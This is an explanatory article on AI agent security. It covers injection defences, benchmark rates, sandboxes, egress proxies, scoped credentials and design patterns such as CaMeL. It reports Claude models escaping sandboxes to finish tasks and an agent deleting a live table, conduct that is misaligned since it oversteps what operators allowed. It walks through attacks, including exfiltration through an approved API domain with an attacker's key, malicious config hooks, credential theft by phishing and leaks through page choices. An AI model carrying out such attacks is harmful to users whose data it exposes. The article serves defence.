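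The eleven cases are weaker evidence for the principles than the tally suggests. The researchers call them representative but don't say how they chose them. Ten come from Rehberger's blog, which is also listed as an author affiliation on the paper. Most of these attacks steal data, so it is unsurprising that the information flow principle was violated every time. The researchers also chose the principles and judged which had failed, and nobody rebuilt the products to see whether the attacks would then fail. For several of the attacks, the researchers concede that the full remedy is still an open research problem. The Chromium team's review of browser flaws was a fairer test because it covered a full year of disclosed vulnerabilities and so included some that the design would not have mitigated. The eleven cases do establish that shipped products had these weaknesses and that concepts from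 the 1970s describe them well, but they can't show what share of future attacks the principles would stop.

They are also "real-world" only in the sense that researchers demonstrated them on real products. A sponsored article in SC Media makes the same point about the best-known attacks on agents. It also cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

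### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Many people connect tools to an agent without making any threat model. For them, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a quick test. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
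- the ability to communicate externally

Access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out may each be reasonable alone, but a user can combine all three by adding one more tool. Sometimes a single tool provides all three. GitHub's official connector could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private code, and open pull requests that made that code public. Simon Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

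Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change state or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third item because it includes deleting a file or making a payment. Meta applies the rule to a bot that manages a user's inbox. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Alternatively, it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

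The rule applies to one session at a time, so an attack that uses memory can get past it. Suppose a user opens a hostile page in a conversation with no private data, and the agent saves a note. That session has A and C. The next session has private data and can fetch pictures, but its only inputs are the user's words and the agent's own memory, so it appears to have only B and C. Each session satisfies the rule, but together they reproduce SpAIware. To prevent this, the designer has to treat memory as untrustworthy input if any session with property A could have written to it.

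An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to clear old test records out of a company database. The agent reads only the company's own code and documents and can't send anything outside, but it mistakes the live customer table for the test data and deletes it.

This agent has only one element of the trifecta, private data. Under the Rule of Two it has properties B and C, so it may run without approval. It closely resembles one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent that can change production systems and satisfies the rule because a filter keeps untrusted data out. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's original diagram, which labelled every combination of two properties "Safe". In the accompanying text, however, Meta writes that the rule supplements least privilege and does not cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

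Both tests are for prompt injection attacks, so neither is wrong about the deleted table. The component-by-component procedure catches the problem because it covers mistakes as well as attacks. The trace would show that the agent's credential can delete live records, and looking for an independent control would lead to the backups. If the same credential can also delete those, the company has no independent control. A credential that works only on the test tables would have prevented the loss.

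### How well model-level defences hold up

Both tests assume that attackers will sometimes take over the model. How often they succeed depends on the defences in and around it, and published figures have often overstated how well those defences work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. The 2025 study used attacks that adapt to the defence. In the automated attacks, a program writes a text, measures how well it worked and uses the result to write the next one. The study also included a contest with more than 500 human participants.

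The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The defences were of four kinds:

- Prompting defences mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of these, and adaptive ones more than 95%.
- Training defences teach the model to ignore injected instructions. For one of them, MetaSecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.
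- Filters scan text for attacks. The adaptive attack beat three of the four more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71%.
- Hidden tests rely on something the attacker doesn't know. One, MELON, runs the agent a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% once the attacker knew the design.

Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine office messages. One told the agent that company policy required it to log a calendar change by deleting a certain file. A filter strict enough to stop that message would also block many genuine notices. Earlier, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues) had reported bypassing eight defences more than half the time.

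Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and let those attacking filters see the detector's confidence score. They tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the attack success rates can't be used to rank the defences. Most of the defences came from research papers and lacked the layers of safeguards that surround a commercial model. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time, so a good score against automated attacks alone is not very reassuring.

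Recent commercial models do much better. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt, and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 1 − (1 − 0.001)^100, or 9.5%. The last column of the table below repeats this calculation for other Claude models.

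| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

Rounding could explain the gap for Opus 4.7, since a true rate of 0.05% would give 4.9% after 100 attempts. But the gap for Opus 4.5, whose figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, is far too large for rounding to explain.

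The likely explanation is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose that only 7% of the test scenarios are vulnerable, and that each attempt on one of those has a 1 in 70 chance of success. The average success rate over all scenarios is then 0.1% per attempt. After 100 attempts on each scenario, an attacker would have broken 76% of the vulnerable ones and none of the others, or 5.3% of the total. Attempts on the same scenario face the same strengths and weaknesses, so a failure makes it more likely that the next attempt will fail too. Attackers who learn from refusals raise the success rate, but in these tests they did not raise it enough to offset this effect. A company whose agent resembles one of the vulnerable scenarios would still face a 76% risk after 100 attempts.

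The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the Opus 5 system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in July 2026. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the comparison with other developers' models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed this benchmark with Gray Swan and two government institutes because Claude models had nearly saturated the older one. The Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 figures are therefore not comparable. Anthropic is also reporting its own model's score on a test it helped build.

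Results also depend heavily on where the model works. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's success rates for attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol as about 0.05% for attacks typed into the chat and 3.77% for attacks hidden in content that an agent reads.

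### Whether robust models are enough

These improvements support a serious objection to the architectural approach. If models become robust enough, the limits around them take engineering effort and make the models less useful while preventing almost nothing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios in browser tests of Opus 5. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the success rate "drops to ~0" when Opus 5 is combined with detection probes and an automatic check on actions.

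Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty, and attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two other replies. Natural language is ambiguous, so a model can't reliably tell from it what the user has authorised. A model's behaviour also varies between runs and with small changes to its input, whereas a reference monitor checks every action against the same written policy. Ambiguity is a problem for the reference monitor too, because somebody still has to turn the user's wishes into that policy.

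The most convincing reply is that resistance to injection does not cover every case. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, whom a robust model is supposed to obey, so the model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect. A limit on where the agent could send data would have stopped the credentials from leaving. Resistance to injection would not have protected the customer table either. Anthropic, which has an incentive to advertise its models' robustness, concludes that protection in the model "can't stand alone".

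How much the difference matters depends on what the agent can do. If the worst outcome is a misleading summary of a public web page, a 2% success rate under repeated attack may be acceptable without further limits. If the agent can pay a company's staff, the owner would need to know the success rate of attacks that nobody has tried yet, which no benchmark can measure. A payment limit outside the model doesn't depend on that rate, but somebody has to set the right limit and enforce it correctly.

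### What feature-level checks still contribute

Checks on individual features make compromises rarer, sometimes much rarer. In Anthropic's tests of Claude in the Chrome browser, improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. VentureBeat reports a fall from 7.03% to 2.09% for Opus 4.8 in a coding environment. The safeguards helped less when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, where the success rate after 200 attempts fell only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Nasr and colleagues succeeded in beating filters but still call them "useful—but limited", and note that they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to deploy.

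These checks can also catch harm that access limits miss. An assistant that is allowed to write to colleagues can send them a false summary without exceeding any permission, and only a check on the content could detect it. Some agents also run where no outside limit is available, so their security depends more on the model's own defences.

The controls that limit damage are features too, and they need the same scrutiny. If the check on the shop's limited token has a bug, the assistant can reach all 50,000 records again. The damage may be severe if one of the few parts in the trusted computing base fails, so designers have to go back to asking whether each part resists attack and whether every request passes through it. OpenAI's check on web addresses was a control of this kind, and three of ChatGPT's apps ran without it.

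## Limiting what a compromised agent can reach

ChatGPT's web-address check was easy to leave out because each app had to include its own. A limit is harder to omit when it is enforced beneath the apps, in the operating system, on the network or in the service that issues credentials. Limits on execution and files control which programs an agent can run and which data it can access on a machine. Network limits control where data can go, and credential limits control what the agent can do in other systems. These limits depend on one another, since even a perfect sandbox does little to protect a customer database if the database password is stored inside the sandbox.

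### Execution and files

An agent that runs code can do whatever the operating system lets that code do, so checking commands in the harness is not enough. If the harness blocks `curl`, a program that sends data over the network, but permits Python, the agent can send the same data with a Python script. The harness checks the command that starts Python but has no control over what the script does afterwards, so NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends putting the limits in the operating system, which applies them to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

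In May 2026 Anthropic described three ways of isolating an agent, one for each of its main products. In claude.ai, the chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system. Containers usually share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, but Anthropic uses gVisor, which handles most of the container's requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. The files disappear after the session, and none of the code runs on the user's computer. This setup protects Anthropic's servers and its other customers more than it protects the user.

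Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine, inside a sandbox that the operating system provides (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux). Commands in the sandbox can read files but can write only in the workspace (the project folder), and by default they can't use the network. A compromised agent can still read a private key elsewhere on the disk, but it has no direct way to send the key out. It can also put malicious code into the project, and the developer may later run that code without a sandbox.

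Cowork, which does office work for people who mostly don't write code, originally ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, files and processes. It can access only the folder the user chooses to share and Claude's own settings folder, not the rest of the computer. Passwords stay in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine.

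| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Files it can damage | What still holds if it gains full rights there |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The session's own | gVisor and the limits around the servers |
| Claude Code | Sandbox on the developer's machine | The project's | Nothing on the machine; only controls elsewhere, such as the company's network |
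| Cowork, original design | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Those in the shared folders | Two of six isolation mechanisms |

The last column matters because a designer who assumes a compromise should also assume that the agent becomes root, the Linux account that can change any setting. Root in a virtual machine controls only that machine's kernel. In Cowork, this kernel enforces four of the six isolation mechanisms, so an agent with root could switch them off. The other two run outside the kernel and would keep working. According to Anthropic, the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machine) and vsock (a channel between the virtual machine and the host) protect the rest of the computer. An agent with root could ruin the shared folder, but it would need a flaw in one of these to get further. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape from a sandbox just to finish a task,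 so a designer can't assume that only attackers will look for such flaws.

Claude Code's sandbox is weaker in this respect because it shares a kernel with everything else on the machine. There is also an easier way out, because a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. Cowork's first version had no component that could grant such an exception.

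derivai, in *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, a newsletter, reports that Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack channels, already gives the agent root. Each session runs in a small virtual machine where Claude has full rights, while the credentials for other services stay outside and network traffic passes through a proxy, an intermediary program that can refuse requests. If that account is right, becoming root gains an attacker nothing that the agent didn't have from the start.

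Cowork can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Under the last option, an agent may still be able to destroy a file's contents by replacing them. Symbolic links, small files that point to another location, can expose files outside the shared folder. Suppose the folder contains a link called `notes` that points to the user's private keys. If the software checks the path before following the link, `notes` passes because it is inside the folder, and the software then opens the keys. The software has to follow the link first, then check that the destination is inside the folder.

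Anthropic later moved the agent loop, the part of the harness that runs the model, from the virtual machine to the host computer, because any fault in starting the virtual machine had made Cowork unusable. The agent's code still runs inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal. It also moved local MCP servers to the host. These are programs that offer tools to an agent through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and they run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts. A compromised agent that can call such a server can therefore do whatever the server's tools allow on the host, and the virtual machine doesn't limit those actions.

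Many Cowork tasks no longer run on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the first remote sessions to July, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* describes a temporary environment on the company's servers that can't reach the user's home or office network. It connects to the user's computer through the desktop app and can reach only the folders the user has connected. The same page warns that isolation limits where the code runs, but not what Claude reads or does. An agent with permission to send mail can send it from any sandbox. If the user lets Claude operate the computer's screen, there is no sandbox between Claude and the apps the user has approved.

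### Settings that run code

NVIDIA's AI red team, which tests systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents:

- Block network access except to known destinations. An attacker could otherwise take data out or control the machine remotely.
- Block writes outside the workspace. Some files there run automatically. For example, `~/.zshrc` runs whenever the user opens a terminal, so an agent that can edit it can get commands to run later, outside the sandbox.
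- Block writes to the agent's configuration files, including those in the workspace.

The third is the strictest. NVIDIA would let a user approve some writes outside the workspace, but it would not let anyone approve a configuration change through the agent. The user has to edit those files by hand. This is because configuration can contain hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, often outside the sandbox. An agent confined to the workspace could write a hook there that runs later. If the project is shared, the hook may also run for everyone who copies the project. Amp, one of the eleven products in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, failed in much the same way when the agent edited its own settings.

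NVIDIA recommends, but does not require, several other measures, such as blocking reads outside the workspace and giving the sandbox its own kernel. That ranking makes sense for data theft, since data the agent can read but not send does little harm, but it relies heavily on the network control.

An attacker can also use configuration files to run code before the agent has done anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, an attacker could put a settings file with a hook into a software project. When a developer downloaded the project to review a proposed change and opened it in Claude Code, the program read the project's settings during start-up, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, and the attacker's hook ran.

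A sandbox around the model's commands doesn't help here, because the model hadn't issued any. Anthropic fixed each case by waiting for the user to decide whether to trust the folder before reading the project's settings or running anything from them. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening for connections from the same machine as they would treat requests from the internet. The fix corrects the order of events but still relies on the user's decision, so a developer who trusts the folder to get on with the review also accepts the hook.

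### Network exits

Egress control limits where an agent can send data it has read. The safest starting point is to block every destination except those on a list, and to enforce that list outside the sandbox. In Claude Tag, all traffic from the sandbox goes through Agent Proxy. According to Anthropic's documentation, the proxy forwards requests that match a credential rule with the credential attached, forwards requests that match only the list of allowed sites without one, and blocks everything else.

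It is easy to overlook small channels through which data can leave, as Claude Code's `ping` leak showed. NVIDIA recommends sending all DNS lookups to designated, trusted name servers. An ordinary name server still passes the query on to whoever runs the domain, so the trusted server also has to refuse suspicious names.

A network limit should ignore the apparent purpose of a request, as a phishing exercise at Anthropic shows. Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt came in an ordinary email asking "can you run this for me?", and Anthropic points out that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

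Preventing the agent from reading the folder with the keys would have stopped the theft as surely as limiting its network access. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox allows reads and denies network access by default, so the network limit would have had to stop the theft.

After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack. The attack text was now in the input of agents that nobody had meant to test. Anthropic added a canary, a distinctive string that would show if an agent picked up the text.

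### The approved domain

A list of allowed destinations can work exactly as written and still let data out. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models, so the list included that address. An outside researcher reported the following attack to Anthropic:

1. The user's shared folder contains a malicious file with hidden instructions and an API key belonging to the attacker.
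2. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions.
3. It reads other files in the folder and uploads them through the API's file storage, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy checks the destination, finds it on the list and lets the upload through.
5. The files arrive in the attacker's own Anthropic account.

Nothing escaped from the virtual machine, and no data went to an unapproved address. The mistake was to consider only where each approved address led. Approving an address permits every function it offers, for every account it accepts. Anthropic's API runs models, which Cowork needs, but it also stores files for anyone who has a key. Similarly, a company that approves a code host so that agents can download libraries has probably also permitted uploads to a stranger's project there.

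Written out, the original check on a request *q* with a list of hosts *L* was

allow *q* if host(*q*) ∈ *L*.

For traffic to its own API, Anthropic added a second condition:

allow *q* if host(*q*) ∈ *L* and key(*q*) = *s*,

where *s* is the token that the system issued to this session. The attacker's upload meets the first condition but fails the second. If Claude uploads the same files with *s*, the request passes, but the files should then go to the account that the session belongs to, where the attacker can't collect them. The new proxy also blocks headers (extra fields in a request) that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, since the address itself could carry data out.

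Anthropic runs the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other API customer. That reason is reasonable, but an agent that gains root in the virtual machine might be able to bypass the proxy or copy the token, unless something outside also checks the traffic. The fix stops an agent that follows instructions in a malicious file, but it is less certain to stop one that has taken over its environment.

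Anthropic had written the failed proxy itself, while the hypervisor and the other widely used components did not fail. The company concludes that designers should be wary of custom components. But no standard component identifies which session a request belongs to, so that part has to be custom, and reviewers should probably start with it.

Data may also leave by routes that bypass the egress control. According to Anthropic's safety page for Cowork, the network settings don't apply to web search, the tool that fetches web pages, or MCP servers, including the one that controls the Chrome browser. A compromised agent could put a customer's details into a search query or type them into a web form. The fetching tool is more limited because it opens only search results and addresses that the user has shared, so an agent can't use it to open an invented address containing stolen data.

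Even so, the agent can leak information by choosing which page to open. If 16 of the attacker's pages are available, opening one of them conveys log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A key of 40 random letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so leaking it this way would take some 60 fetches. That is slower and more conspicuous than a single upload, but egress control can do little more to limit leaks when the agent needs the web.

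### Whose permissions the agent uses

Operators can close off files and networks, but most useful agents also act in outside systems, where their permissions determine what a compromise can do. Such an agent can become a confused deputy, like the procurement agent that approved an attacker's payments. The outside system checks only the agent's permissions, so prompt injection can let an attacker who has no permissions use the agent's.

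An agent that serves one person can use that person's accounts. In a shared Slack channel, however, using one member's accounts would expose that member's private documents to everyone else. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes the alternative, in which the agent has its own account in each system and an administrator decides what those accounts can do in each channel. The systems log the agent's actions under the agent's name. If something goes wrong, the administrator can revoke one identity without searching through dozens of employees' accounts.

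Separate accounts remove one confused deputy problem but create another. If a channel's settings give Claude access to a code repository, a member who can't open that repository can ask Claude to read it. Anthropic acknowledges that this is unusual but considers it necessary for agents that work for a whole team. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls this "authorization laundering" and lists it first among the product's risks.

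At present, anyone who can call on Claude in a channel can in effect reach everything the channel's settings allow Claude to reach. Anthropic plans an additional check that would further limit Claude to what the requesting member can reach alone. This would stop members from using Claude to get at something they are forbidden to access, but Claude posts its answer in the thread, where members with fewer permissions can read it. To prevent that too, the channel's settings must allow Claude to reach only what every member can reach alone. Anthropic says administrators can set up channels this way by fitting each one to its least-privileged member. The article also says that the teams getting the most from Claude give it generous access from the start, which is a reason to set broader limits.

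None of this stops an injected instruction that stays within *C*. A separate identity limits the damage and makes it traceable to the agent, but an attacker who controls the agent can do everything the identity permits.

### Tokens for a single task

An identity that lasts for months has to cover every task the agent might do, so OpenAI's guide separates identity from authority. The identity records which software is running and where. For each task, the system creates a task token that states the purpose and scope of the work and is tied to that running agent and to the person or system that started it. A service then exchanges the task token for narrower credentials, each valid for a short time and for a specific resource and action.

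The short lifetime mainly limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. If a token lasts 15 minutes, a thief who copies it has at most 15 minutes to use it, and 7.5 on average if the theft happens at a random moment. A compromised agent that is still running can request another token when the first expires, so its limits must come from the token's scope and from a rule that the service stops issuing tokens when the task ends. As an example of narrow scope, Anthropic's documentation says that an agent in Claude Code's cloud environments can upload changes only to the branch (the separate line of development) it is working on.

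Stopping an agent doesn't cancel the tokens it has already given to other services, and work already under way can continue after a token is cancelled. OpenAI advises companies to be able to stop the agent and cancel its tokens, and to check that the service that received a token has stopped too. Short token lifetimes help when this fails, because a forgotten token expires on its own.

### Keeping the secret outside

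Even a correctly scoped credential can be stolen if the agent can read it. Credential brokers prevent this by holding the secret elsewhere and adding it to requests after they leave the agent's environment. Anthropic uses this method in Claude Duet, a personal agent it released as a research preview in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* describes two routes. For connected apps, a separate service adds the sign-in token when the agent makes a request. For websites, the user types the password into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it directly to a browser in a cloud virtual machine.

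The agent operates that browser with commands to open pages, click and type. It can't read the cookies that websites use to recognise signed-in users, because an attacker who copied one could use it like a password until it expired. The form gives attackers something new to imitate, and Anthropic warns users about fake password requests that claim to come from Duet.

Password managers are becoming brokers too. Help Net Security's *Claude can now sign into websites with 1Password without exposing your credentials* (2026) reports on an extension that fills in the sign-in page for Claude after the user approves with a fingerprint or similar check. Because this puts the password in a page that Claude is about to read, the extension checks that no secret is exposed before it returns control. It also clears the fields if the sign-in fails. 1Password says it releases each credential to a single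 Claude session and requires a new approval for each new session.

Brokers protect the secret, but an agent that has signed in can still use the account, as *1Password Now Has A Tool For Logging Agents Into Your Accounts* points out. It could order goods or delete messages without ever learning the password. On some sites it could also create a new API key and read it from the page, obtaining a new secret even though the broker had protected the original. The account therefore needs its own limits, such as requiring another approval to create keys.

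All the secrets are now in one place, and the broker belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB), like the service that issues the shop's tokens. A company that would rather not leave that store with its AI provider can sometimes host it itself. According to Anthropic's *Articles* page, customers have been able to host Anthropic's Managed Agents since November 2026, along with the credentials and session history.

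### One request from task token to resource

The example of the shop's assistant shows how these parts fit together. Its steps combine OpenAI's token exchange with a credential proxy like the one in Claude Tag, and the details are illustrative.

1. Customer 31,204 signs in and asks where her parcel is. The case system, which the agent can't change, creates a task token for this case. It permits the agent to read her record and reply to her.
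2. The model requests her record. The sandbox sends a request to the database for `/customers/31204`, with no key in it.
3. The request can leave only through the proxy, which checks the destination, the path and the type of operation. Reading a customer record is on the list. Deleting one is not.
4. The proxy, which holds the task token for this session, presents it to the issuing service. The service checks that the case is still open and returns a credential that reads record 31,204 for five minutes.
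5. The proxy removes any key that the sandbox has put into the request, attaches the new credential and sends the request on.
6. The database checks the credential, returns the record, and logs the agent and the case.
7. The record goes back to the sandbox, and the credential stays outside.

Suppose a hidden instruction makes the model request record 31,205. The proxy may allow the request because its rule covers customer records in general, but the database rejects it because the credential opens only record 31,204. If the model tries to send the record to an outside server, the proxy blocks it at step 3. Step 5 prevents a repeat of the approved-domain attack, in which the agent used the attacker's key.

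The customer number in step 1 has to come from the sign-in. If the case system took it from the message, or let the model supply it, an attacker could claim to be customer 31,205. The system would then issue him a narrow, short-lived credential for that customer, and every later check would pass.

The agent can still misuse data it was allowed to read. It can give the customer a false delivery date or copy her address into its memory.

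### Separate memories

An attack can bypass all of these limits through memory that persists between tasks, as the five-day attack on the shop did. A separate memory for each user would have contained that attack, but a note from one task could still affect the same user's next task unless memory is also separated by task.

In Claude Tag, each private channel has its own memory store, while entries from public channels are shared across the workspace, according to Anthropic's glossary for the product. A note planted in one private channel therefore can't reach the others, but one careless or hostile member could influence Claude in every public channel by adding a note in any of them.

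Cowork now shares more information between tasks. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that cloud tasks use what Claude remembers from chats, and that what comes up in a task carries back to chat. Sessions that run locally don't use memory. The move to the cloud took the agent's code off the user's computer but, since August 2026, has also connected tasks that the local version keeps apart. This could leave someone who uses Cowork to read documents from strangers less secure overall, depending on what else Claude can reach.

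Duet users can open separate channels for different topics, but ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) reports that all the channels share one memory, so they don't form a trust boundary. A hidden instruction in a newsletter could make Duet save a note that it later reads while handling invoices, although Duet still has to ask before it makes a payment. Disconnecting an app doesn't remove what Duet has already learned from it, according to Help Net Security.

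Text also persists outside product memory. Anthropic lists project instruction files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents, and an injection in any of them loads again whenever the agent starts. If each task has a separate memory but every task can write to the same project folder, an injection can still pass from one task to another. NVIDIA's ban on editing configuration covers the instruction files, but an agent can hardly do its job without writing to the project folder. Keeping tasks separate there means giving each one its own copy of the folder and reviewing the changes before another task uses them.

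## Keeping untrusted content from choosing actions

An agent can stay within every limit on files, networks and credentials and still follow a stranger's instructions. Suppose an assistant is allowed to email only its user's colleagues. A hidden instruction in an outside email can make it ask one of them to approve a payment. The recipient is permitted, the credential is valid and no data leaves the company.

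An ordinary agent alternates between reading and deciding, so any text it has read can influence every later action. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) notes that current models can't enforce the boundary between instructions and data. A designer can still control what enters the model's input, and when. If the model has to choose its actions before it reads any untrusted content, instructions hidden in that content can't affect which actions it chooses. Alternatively, a second model without tools can read the content.

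### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, all designed so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action once an agent has taken it in. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits the agent's freedom.

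| Pattern | What the model sees | What it may decide | What an injection can still alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The user's request, but no results | Which action to take from a fixed list | Nothing through outside data; a hostile request can pick the wrong action |
| Plan-then-execute | The request while planning, tool results later | The list of tool calls, before any results arrive | What goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
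| Map-reduce | Each reading model sees one document; the final step sees only their restricted answers | Each reading model answers a narrow question; the final step acts on the answers | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | The privileged model sees the request; the quarantined model sees untrusted text | The privileged model chooses tool calls; the quarantined model only produces text | The text that the quarantined model produces |
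| Code-then-execute | The request, while writing a program | The whole program, including its calls to tools and other models | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The request at first, then only what the system keeps | A query, then the wording of the answer | The choice of query, and any text that the system keeps |

The action selector, the strictest design, limits the model to a fixed list of actions. A support chatbot might only be able to send a link to the customer's last order or to the page for changing a password. The chatbot is as safe as the actions on its list, but it can't handle requests that the developers didn't foresee.

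Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to a plan before it reads the calendar: read the calendar, then send one email to John's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step or change the address, but it can change the contents of the email. The plan must also specify more than which tools to use. If a file-sorting assistant commits only to using `find` and `mv`, an injection can still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

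Map-reduce suits jobs with many documents, such as finding this month's invoices and mailing them to the accountants. A separate model reads each file and answers yes or no, and the final step sends the files marked yes. An attacker can write a malicious file that gets sent as an invoice, but they could do the same by forging an invoice, and the file can't affect what happens to the others.

The dual-model pattern comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). The privileged model can use tools but never receives untrusted text. To use something from an email, it calls the quarantined model, which has no tools, and gets back only the name of a variable that holds the answer. Ordinary software inserts the real value when it makes the tool call. Code-then-execute extends this by having the privileged model write a complete program in advance.

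Context minimisation defends mainly against hostile users. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the request before the model writes its answer, so the instruction is no longer in the model's context.

### What the patterns leave open

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten assistants. For six of them, the most secure design that still does the job has a weakness that the researchers describe. For two more, a customer service chatbot and a coding agent, they call a successful attack unlikely or presume that it would be harmless. They don't assess the security of the final design for a booking assistant. The medical chatbot's final design is the only one they judge to rule out injection.

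The six remaining weaknesses vary in seriousness. A malicious product review can still promote its own product, much as an ordinary fake review can. A job applicant can hide a line in a CV that makes the quarantined model overstate their years of experience. The email assistant's weakness is worse, because when its quarantined model drafts a reply to an attacker's message, the draft can contain private data in invisible characters, and the privileged model will send it without checking it.

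The medical chatbot is better protected because its summary of the patient's symptoms has to fit a form with no free text. That works only if the form covers whatever the patient needs to describe. In the other cases, the attacker loses control of the actions but keeps some control over the data, and the harm depends on what the agent does with that data. The ten cases are design exercises, and the researchers did not build and attack the systems.

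### CaMeL

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") addresses the data that the dual-model pattern leaves exposed. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw they found in his earlier design. For example, a user asks the system to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model looks for the address, but a hidden instruction in the notes makes it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it never read the hidden instruction.

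CaMeL handles a request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
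4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and the people who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities". A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their tags against a policy. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

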